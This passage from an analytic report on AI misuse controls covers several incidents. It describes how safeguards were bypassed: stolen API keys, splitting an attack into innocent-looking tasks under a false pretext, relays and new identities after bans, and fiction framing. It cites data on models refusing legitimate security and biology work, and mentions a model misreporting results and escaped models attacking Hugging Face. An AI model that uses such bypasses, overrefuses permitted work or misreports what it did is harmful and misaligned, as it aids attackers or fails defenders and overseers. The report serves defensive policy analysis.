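Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the harm each success would cause, *p(t)* the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of how long people persist. Safeguards reduce *p(t)* for any *t*. For example, if a plan takes six months with an unguarded model and safeguards add four months, everyone who gives up before the tenth month fails.

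In this model, the delays from each layer add up instead of multiplying, so even a weak safeguard that slows a misuser by a week gives some protection. A universal bypass can make the layers fail together, removing most of the added time at once. In one simulation, risk took three months to rise above the company's limit after such a bypass appeared, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A company that responded within a month would have kept the risk below the limit. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say it suits slow plans much better than harms that need only a few requests.

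Forecasters have estimated the combined effect of controls run by different bodies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong general forecasting records, about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models' weights were kept private, the models were protected against bypasses, and DNA companies were legally required to screen both customers and orders.

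On these figures, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. But requiring private weights closes much of the easiest alternative route, so the estimate is little guide to what safeguards and screening would achieve while that route stays open. The estimate is also a set of opinions about a hypothetical world. Most of the participants didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that general forecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did.

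Specialists broadly agree that layers are the right approach. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, January 2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. Its summary says the experts "converged on the value of layered defenses", from safeguards on models and checks on DNA orders to monitoring and preparation for a successful attack. The detailed findings are more cautious in places, and one passage attributes the preference for a layered approach to "several attendees". The paper reports no vote or count.

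Agreement of this kind is reasonable evidence that layered defence is worth trying, because the participants knew the field and could have pointed out an obvious flaw. It isn't evidence of how much protection the layers give, because nobody at the meeting had measured that. It also shouldn't count as 50 independent opinions, because two organisations chose the guests and their own staff wrote the three background papers that participants received in advance. Any mistake in those papers could have influenced everyone.

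## What happened when real misuse met these controls?

In most documented cases, an AI company noticed the misuse first, usually after some harm was done. Closing the accounts often failed to end the operation. Police and courts got involved later, if at all, and banks, professional bodies and export officials hardly appear. This is partly because much of what outsiders know about AI misuse comes from the companies' own reports.

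### Selling access with stolen keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' access keys to make prohibited images with an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft. The keys had been stolen from several customers, and in February 2025 Microsoft still did not know exactly how. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out its allegations against a group it calls Storm-2139.

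The keys gave the group model access, computing power and the cover of someone else's good reputation all at once. Its members wrote software that let less skilled people use the keys, and sold them access. The software also showed users when a filter had rejected a request, which helped them learn what would get through. According to Microsoft, they made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

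In December 2024, about five months after the discovery, Microsoft sued under computer intrusion, copyright and racketeering laws that predate generative AI. It obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) recounts that members of the group began to blame one another when the court papers became public in January, and that some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse the others. A month later the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

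Little evidence suggests that arrests followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two other cases, but for Storm-2139 it mentions only the court order and the seizure. An American civil court can take a web address away from someone in Iran but has little other power over that person.

Attackers can still get access by using stolen keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. Working alone, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, while the traffic blended in with that of the keys' real owners. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. People from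 the same criminal network once went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that takes weeks can't protect the first victim of such a fast attack, though it may protect later ones.

### Two hacking campaigns

A misuser can also get past the checks with a plausible story. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believes worked for the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The operators had told the model they were testing defences for security firms, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The model did 80–90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

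The safeguards let the separate tasks through, but the sustained activity eventually set off detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them and told the authorities and some of the affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. The company also found evidence that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, and banning accounts does not remove back doors already in victims' networks.

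The group mostly used free, standard security-testing software, so it needed very little from the rest of the acquisition chain, and banks and exporters had almost nothing to question. The model's errors were apparently more of a hindrance. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

In the campaign against roughly fifty organisations described in Anthropic's 2026 report, two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group took student records from an education company and citizens' details from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also ran an ongoing search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, one part of which found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

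Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the operators had already got past its regional block. Anthropic banned their accounts and added monitoring, but it doesn't say how long they had been active, and they presumably kept the flaws they had found. A professional code might have had some effect through a university or a future employer, but neither seems to have played any part in stopping the students.

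Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but the public could use Fable for only about two months of the period the report covers. The distillation case is better evidence of the safeguards' effect. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. They turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker protection.

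### A filter that worked, and an operator who came back

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's biology filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, although it might also have helped with vaccines. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform sent their traffic through American servers under an arrangement that kept no record of the content. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model.

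Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay, and told the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further on ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm, so this may not have been misuse in the sense used here. The case still tests the controls, because a malicious customer could have used the same platform. The filter worked on every request linked to the application. The account ban should have had longer-lasting consequences, but it lasted less than a week.

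In a separate case, the filters had a more lasting effect. A researcher working on bird flu used Claude for weeks, but the filters kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and a sibling at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed an educator and five students, and finally herself.

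OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, for misuse connected with violence. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it because it saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns.

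The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded OpenAI's ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after the police had published her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

Other organisations also had information about her. Police knew about her mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. She had also used the gaming platform Roblox to make a game about shooting people in a mall. It had seven visits, and Roblox removed it the day after the killings.

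The police therefore had some control over the physical materials, and OpenAI had some knowledge of what she was thinking about. A referral in June 2025 would have given the police that knowledge too. It might have changed a decision about the guns, or the police might have found no grounds to act, since OpenAI's reviewers had seen no credible plan.

It is still unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In September, *Mother Jones* alleged, without describing its sources, that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). A later media report alleged that it also advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*,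 2026). If either allegation is true, the model's safeguards also failed, not just the decision about whether to alert the police.

The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and details of the conversations, and in September ordered it to produce them. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

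### Who else noticed?

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, outside investigators from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped the company off about a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic. The operator was using Claude to write propaganda for a radio station, which was already broadcasting it daily. Anthropic removed the account.

No bank, police force or seller of materials was the first to detect the misuse in any of these cases. There may well be cases where one of them was, but banks keep their reports confidential, and police who arrest someone over a suspicious purchase may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

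The table sets the main cases against the layers. It includes a Russian buyer of restricted equipment, whose case bears on export controls.

| Case | Supplier checks | Law and police | Money, professional codes and transfer restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm-2139 | Stolen keys got in; Microsoft noticed in July 2024 | A court order took down a website; no reported arrests | Users paid for access, but no payment company is known to have noticed |
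| 2025 espionage | Monitoring caught it after a handful of break-ins | Anthropic told the authorities; no reported arrests | No known role |
| Fifty organisations | Anthropic banned the accounts after several break-ins | No reported arrests | No known role |
| Virology platform | A filter blocked the request; the operator returned within days | Anthropic told the authorities | No known role |
| Russian buyer | Anthropic closed the account | No reported action | The buyer planned routes around European export controls |
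| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI closed one account and missed another | Police had removed guns and returned them; OpenAI gave no warning | No known role |

### Where the warnings stopped

Export officials see only what a buyer chooses to write on an application, but Anthropic could read what one buyer was telling Claude. The buyer, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could obtain European-made goods, and to draft enquiries that hid who would receive the goods. Briefings to the buyer's director openly described the plan as a way to evade European trade controls.

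The scheme was hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary office work. Anthropic eventually banned the account. It says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry where appropriate, but its description of this case does not mention warning the manufacturers or export officials. They had more use for the information than Anthropic did, because a manufacturer that knows the route can refuse the order, while a banned procurement manager can still write emails without the chatbot.

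Information was not shared for different reasons in different cases. OpenAI concluded that the account did not meet its rule for calling the police, and it also failed to connect two accounts on its own service. The companies that owned the hacktivist's stolen keys may not have known about the theft. In the virology case, Anthropic did pass the warning on, but the operator still regained access, so better sharing would not have been enough without a way to recognise the same person under a new name.

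### What changed afterwards

OpenAI has made it easier for its staff to refer a user to the police. *Helping people when they need it most*, which set out the earlier policy, said that the company "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. *Our commitment to community safety* keeps nearly the same test but says that the company does notify the police when a case meets it. Reviewers can also now find a risk when the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI wrote that under the new rules it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed and got no answer.

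The company also promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. Solomon wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report on them (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

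Changes in the law have come more slowly. In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) quotes an advocate saying the bill's effect would depend on details still to come. In September British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to ensure someone is accountable for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then said Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, found it unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or another bill.

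People who want reform disagree about what it should do. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objects that restricting who may use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. The law professor Michael Geist, writing in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) while ministers were pressing OpenAI to change, wants companies to be more open about their rules but does not want them to report more users. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned in The Straits Times against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police.

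Their worry is reasonable, because many people write violent things to a chatbot and very few kill anyone. But OpenAI had already flagged this account, and its staff had considered a referral. A rule for cases that reviewers have escalated would expose far fewer people than a duty to forward every violent conversation. For now, OpenAI sets its own threshold for most cases and could raise it again.

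Anthropic's changes have mostly been technical. After the 2025 espionage campaign, it improved its filters for hacking and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier. It has since added filters for explosives and weapons development. It also concluded from the biology cases that filters can't distinguish good intentions from bad in advanced research, and that the most capable biology tools should therefore go only to users it has vetted.

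### What the companies' reports leave out

Anthropic warns that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse". It chose them because they were notable or new, so they are useful for learning how controls can fail but not how often. Anthropic also studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but that sample leaves out hackers it never detected.

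A company also sees only its own part of an operation. Anthropic can watch someone write propaganda or hacking tools, but has to rely on others to learn what happened next. It often withholds names and evidence, so outsiders cannot check many of its judgements about who was responsible. Sometimes it has good reasons, such as protecting scientists who may have done nothing wrong.

Companies have reasons to publish some cases and keep quiet about others. A company that reports stopping a campaign makes its monitoring look good, and Anthropic's biology cases support its argument for keeping customers' data and vetting users. A missed case is more likely to come out if someone gets hurt, as OpenAI's did. Microsoft wrote that its lawsuit had a "powerful deterrent impact" on Storm-2139. Its evidence was the alarm among members whose messages it could see, which is weak evidence of whether they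 stopped or moved elsewhere.

Anthropic reported that it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science. This count gives a better sense of proportion than a list of the worst cases, but it leaves out anyone who hid their connection to such an institution.

Tips from outsiders could help show how much misuse a company misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent investigators found 20 operations on a company's service and the company had already caught 15 of them. It would then be catching about three-quarters of operations of that kind. One tip about a radio station is far too little for such an estimate, and the operations outsiders find are probably easier to spot than the rest.

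The number of published cases can't show whether the controls are working, because nobody knows whether more misuse goes undetected or is deterred. Undetected misuse makes the controls look better than they are, while deterred misuse makes them look worse, since someone who reads about a lawsuit and decides not to sell stolen keys leaves no record.

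## How do you stop harmful use without stopping useful work?

No supplier can block every harmful use of AI without also blocking some useful work, because attackers and defenders often need the same help. A supplier can make fewer mistakes by looking for a second, unrelated kind of evidence before acting against anyone, and by vetting professionals in advance. Both measures reduce people's privacy somewhat, and vetting favours organisations with the time and contacts to get through it.

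### The same request from two people

The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* points out that a laboratory has to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Similarly, a security analyst who wants to remove a piece of malware and a criminal who wants to copy it may ask a model the same question about how it survives a restart. A control that helps the analyst and stops the criminal has to distinguish them by purpose, which nobody can see directly.

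A tool built for useful work can also be turned to harmful use within hours. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company described how they had taken a model they built to predict toxicity and made it search for more toxic molecules instead of less toxic ones. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* argues that all research can be used for both good and harm, so lists of known pathogens remain essential but are of very limited use against new threats. Even if that is right, some harmful uses are much easier to recognise than others.

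The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied this difference in weapons technologies. They rate each technology on distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use) and integration (how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it). Distinguishability depends on the technology's appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. A treaty needs closer inspection when distinguishability is low, but states tend to refuse close inspection when integration is high because it exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty.

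They applied these ratings to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, and looked at which ones states had managed to limit.

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Widely used? | What states agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range missiles, 1970s | Yes | No | Limits that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| Warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Yes | Limits on tonnage, without inspections |
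| Nuclear technology | No | No | A ban on new nuclear powers, with intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1970s and 1980s | No | Yes | Nothing, after three rounds of talks |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last category a dead zone. It includes cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology. States failed to agree on almost every technology in it. The only agreement they reached was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

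The evidence is thin in places, since only two of the 29 cases were both easy to recognise and narrowly used. Rockets are a more persuasive case, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown visibly larger. The Americans dropped their demand and the two governments agreed on limits, though better satellites and a more even balance of forces probably helped too.

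AI does badly on both ratings. The same model can write software for a hospital or a criminal, a user can switch between the two purposes with a single sentence, and businesses use it for all kinds of ordinary work. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, although AI was not among their 24 technologies, which were all weapons or vehicles for carrying them.

Their theory is about agreements between states. An AI company checking its own customers is better placed than a treaty inspector because it doesn't need a rival's permission and already has the requests. But it faces a similar trade-off, because closer checks reveal more about innocent customers' business. Banks and hospitals have objected to such scrutiny, much as governments object to inspectors.

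### Ten misusers among ten million users

Misusers are also rare, so most of the people flagged by even an accurate detector will be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has 10 million users and 10 of them are misusers. Its detector catches 99% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 10 misusers and 10,000 innocent people, so a flagged person has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a misuser.

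In general, let *m* be the share of users who are misusers, *s* the share of misusers the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent users it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is a misuser is:

P = ms / (ms + (1 − m)f)

When *m* is this small, reducing *f* helps far more than raising *s*. A detector that caught every misuser would find, on average, 0.1 more misusers, while halving the false alarms would spare 5,000 people.

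Suppose the company runs a second check of the same quality on everyone the first one flagged. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, only about 10 innocent people remain flagged, and the chance that someone flagged by both is a misuser rises to about one in two. That would justify careful review by a person, but not an arrest.

| Checks | Misusers flagged, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged |
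| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Two, unrelated | 9.8 | 10 |
| Two, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9.8 | 5,000 |
| Two, unrelated, but the second catches only half of misusers | 5 | 10 |

A second filter that reads the same conversation is a poor choice, because if the first filter flagged a novelist's question, the second probably will too. Evidence from another layer is more likely to be independent. Most novelists and students who ask how to grow dangerous bacteria never order a culture, so a check of sales records would clear nearly all of them. An employer can also confirm that it hired a security tester. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that a check on purchases would also clear a misuser who is still planning and has not ordered anything.

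Misusers are likely to make up a larger share of the customers of a company that sells unusual goods. If the same 10 misusers were among a DNA company's 10,000 customers, a single check of this quality would flag about 10 misusers and 10 innocent people.

Combining evidence from different companies reduces users' privacy. If the companies pooled records on all 10 million users, they would expose everyone to find ten people. If the AI company asked only about the users it had flagged, it would expose far fewer, but it would be telling sellers that their customers were under suspicion, and the suspicion would nearly always be wrong. Cryptographers have ways to compare two lists and reveal only the names on both, which in this example would expose about 20 people. Even so, both companies would need a verified name for every customer, including many whom the AI company now knows only by an email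 address. Those records would attract thieves, as Cato warned that logs of security work would.

### Security workers whom the safeguards stopped

False alarms are not spread evenly across users. If 9,000 of the 10,000 false alarms in the example involved a group of 100,000 security professionals, the company would wrongly flag 9% of those professionals and only about 0.01% of everyone else.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students had made while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American college competition. Three models refused or only vaguely answered 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them, and 34.3% for analysing malware.

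It did not help students to tell the models that they had permission. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned it mostly when a request sounded alarming, so the researchers also reworded refused requests to leave it out. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, although some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try without the rewording. A criminal can also claim to have permission, so the claim is useful evidence only if somebody outside the conversation can confirm it.

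The three models dated from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the problem remains. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, which then tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. It had to submit the attacker's commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

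In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) writes that having to switch models delayed Hugging Face's response. He doubts that most organisations could have switched, since few are in the business of hosting open-weight models.

Vetted researchers still run into refusals. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports their complaints that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal on another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Some teams have moved to running open-weight models on their own computers. This also protects their secrets, since an undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

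Others object to the vetting itself. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer says Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards stopped it from fixing the flaw. The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but complained that this meant handing over an identity document, waiting several working days and giving up any exemption from data retention.

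### Blocked biology

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms in biology. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had been "necessary to be overly conservative" and to block most queries tied to biology work. Silicon Canals reported that asking the model what a prion is sent the question to a weaker model. Anthropic relaxed the safeguards in August, but acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to the weaker model.

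Individual researchers have described working under such limits. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is by a scientist who answered the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines and tried ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help with the design. The scientist asks whether models could recognise good intentions. One person's experience can't show how much research the safeguards have delayed, and nobody seems to have measured that.

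Refusing more requests does not necessarily catch more dangerous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as agents. The models refused a significant share of routine tasks, yet missed many concealed hazards. Their refusals followed the wording of a request, so a model might reject a harmless task with an alarming keyword and overlook a hazard hidden in a file describing a protein's structure. A filter that makes both kinds of error can improve on both, so some of the disruption to biologists' work comes from crude filters rather than an unavoidable trade-off. *BioTIER* (2026) argues for refusing to provide the most dangerous information, not refusing whole areas of biology.

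### Defenders in allied countries

Governments can cause the same kind of harm on a larger scale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost Anthropic's two best models after the June 2026 directive, without warning or contractual remedy. Some businesses had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task.

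Woodward and Rogoyski do not name any attack that succeeded because of the interruption. They think the danger lies mostly in the future, since basic failings such as unpatched systems still explain most break-ins. But an interruption can have lasting effects if allies learn from it not to rely on a supplier. They compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because the American government could switch off GPS for civilians.

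How much a defender loses without the best models depends on the work. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* reports that Hadrian, a security company in Amsterdam, used ordinary models to find hundreds of flaws in open-source software within hours. The gap was wide on harder tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 test by the British and American governments in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, tried to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41.

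### Who should get the stronger model?

AI companies address this problem through privileged access, which gives vetted defenders more help than the public gets. *BioSecBench-Refusal* supports the same principle in biology, arguing that a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard as a consumer chatbot.

Privileged access can also make harmful use easier to recognise. If most professional testers worked through approved accounts, a request for a working attack from an ordinary account would look more suspicious. In the invented example, moving the 100,000 professionals to a vetted service could prevent up to 9,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, but it would also make their accounts more attractive to steal.

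For now, companies mostly choose who qualifies, although Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that some leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A company may favour its largest customers, and a government may favour its own citizens. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that developers' judgement alone should not govern tools that can find thousands of exploitable flaws, and calls for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski want countries without frontier developers to negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee could protect a French hospital from suddenly losing access because of a decision in Washington, but their example of GPS suggests that allies would not fully trust it.

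Privileged access tends to go to organisations that are already strong, whoever chooses the recipients. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* contrasts the American companies that had special access to these capabilities with Hugging Face, another American company, which was blocked during an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski expect well-resourced defenders to gain while others fall further behind. A small hospital with old computers faces the same attackers as a bank, but may have no staff available to apply for access.

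This objection is weaker when the defender maintains widely used software. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos, according to Techzine, and fixing them protects anyone who updates the software, including people who could not have obtained Mythos themselves. That is a good reason to give maintainers of such software early access, even if their organisations are small.

The objection is much stronger for an organisation that has to investigate a break-in on its own network, because it needs help that day. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* advises every company that defends software to get a verified account before an incident, and says some applicants report approval within one business day. Many small organisations will not think of this in time. AI companies could approve the security firms and public agencies that these organisations call after an attack. A village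 clinic, for example, would then not need its own account, but it would have to let one more outsider see its data.

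## What changes when the thing controlled can be copied?

Controls on model weights have to work before the first copy leaks, because nobody can collect the copies afterwards. Enriched uranium is easier to control. It is scarce, a bomb or a reactor uses it up, and inspectors can detect a theft by weighing what remains. Governments can sometimes get it back. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The thief can then make a thousand more copies for the price of the storage.

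*Superintelligence Strategy* compares uranium with AI chips, a fairer comparison because officials can count both. But someone who obtains a finished model skips months of training on thousands of chips and needs only a small fraction of those chips to run it.

### Four ways to pass on a capability

AI capabilities can spread without a physical shipment in four ways. A developer can publish a model's weights, a thief can steal them, a customer can use the model remotely, or a competitor can distil it by training a new model on its answers. The five kinds of control work very differently in each case.

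| Control | Published weights | Stolen weights | Remote access | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National law | Punishes later crimes; could set conditions before release | Punishes the theft and later crimes | Applies in full | Mostly a contract dispute, though false accounts may be fraud |
| Financial controls | Fall away, because the download is free | Can freeze the money of a known thief | Record a payment but not its purpose | May help trace who pays for false accounts |
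| Professional codes | Apply to the decision to publish | Apply to insiders | Apply to staff who review requests | Weak, because distillation is also a normal method |
| Transfer restrictions | Mostly fall away, because published software is generally exempt | Add a further offence, if a rule lists weights | Apply to rented chips, and to a model if a government orders it | Apply to chips for training, not to the answers |
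| Supplier checks | Fall away, except at companies that host the model | Fall away | Apply in full | Apply only while the competitor collects answers |

Offering a model only through remote access leaves the most controls in place. Once a company publishes the weights, it permanently loses the power to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

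The release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking skills, involved both kinds of access. In August 2026 its developer, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. About two weeks later, Zhipu published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

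The safeguards inside the model gave little protection after that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but AISI found much the same with earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers simply tried again a few times.

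### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and nobody else sees the requests. Copies can also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

There seems to be no public case from 2026 of anyone stealing a leading closed model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed, and a company that discovered one might keep quiet. California's frontier AI law treats the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury.

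RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the systems that hold weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents fixing known flaws in those systems as a manageable technical problem and insiders as a much harder one, because strict security also slows honest staff.

The size of the file helps the defender a little. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes about two weeks, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic. The limit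 doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, so companies also require two people to approve access to them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distilling a model requires only its answers, not its weights. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is a leak when a competitor distils a model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could reach, so checking accounts one at a time would have found little. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because the competitor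 copies the abilities it wants and has no need to copy the refusals.

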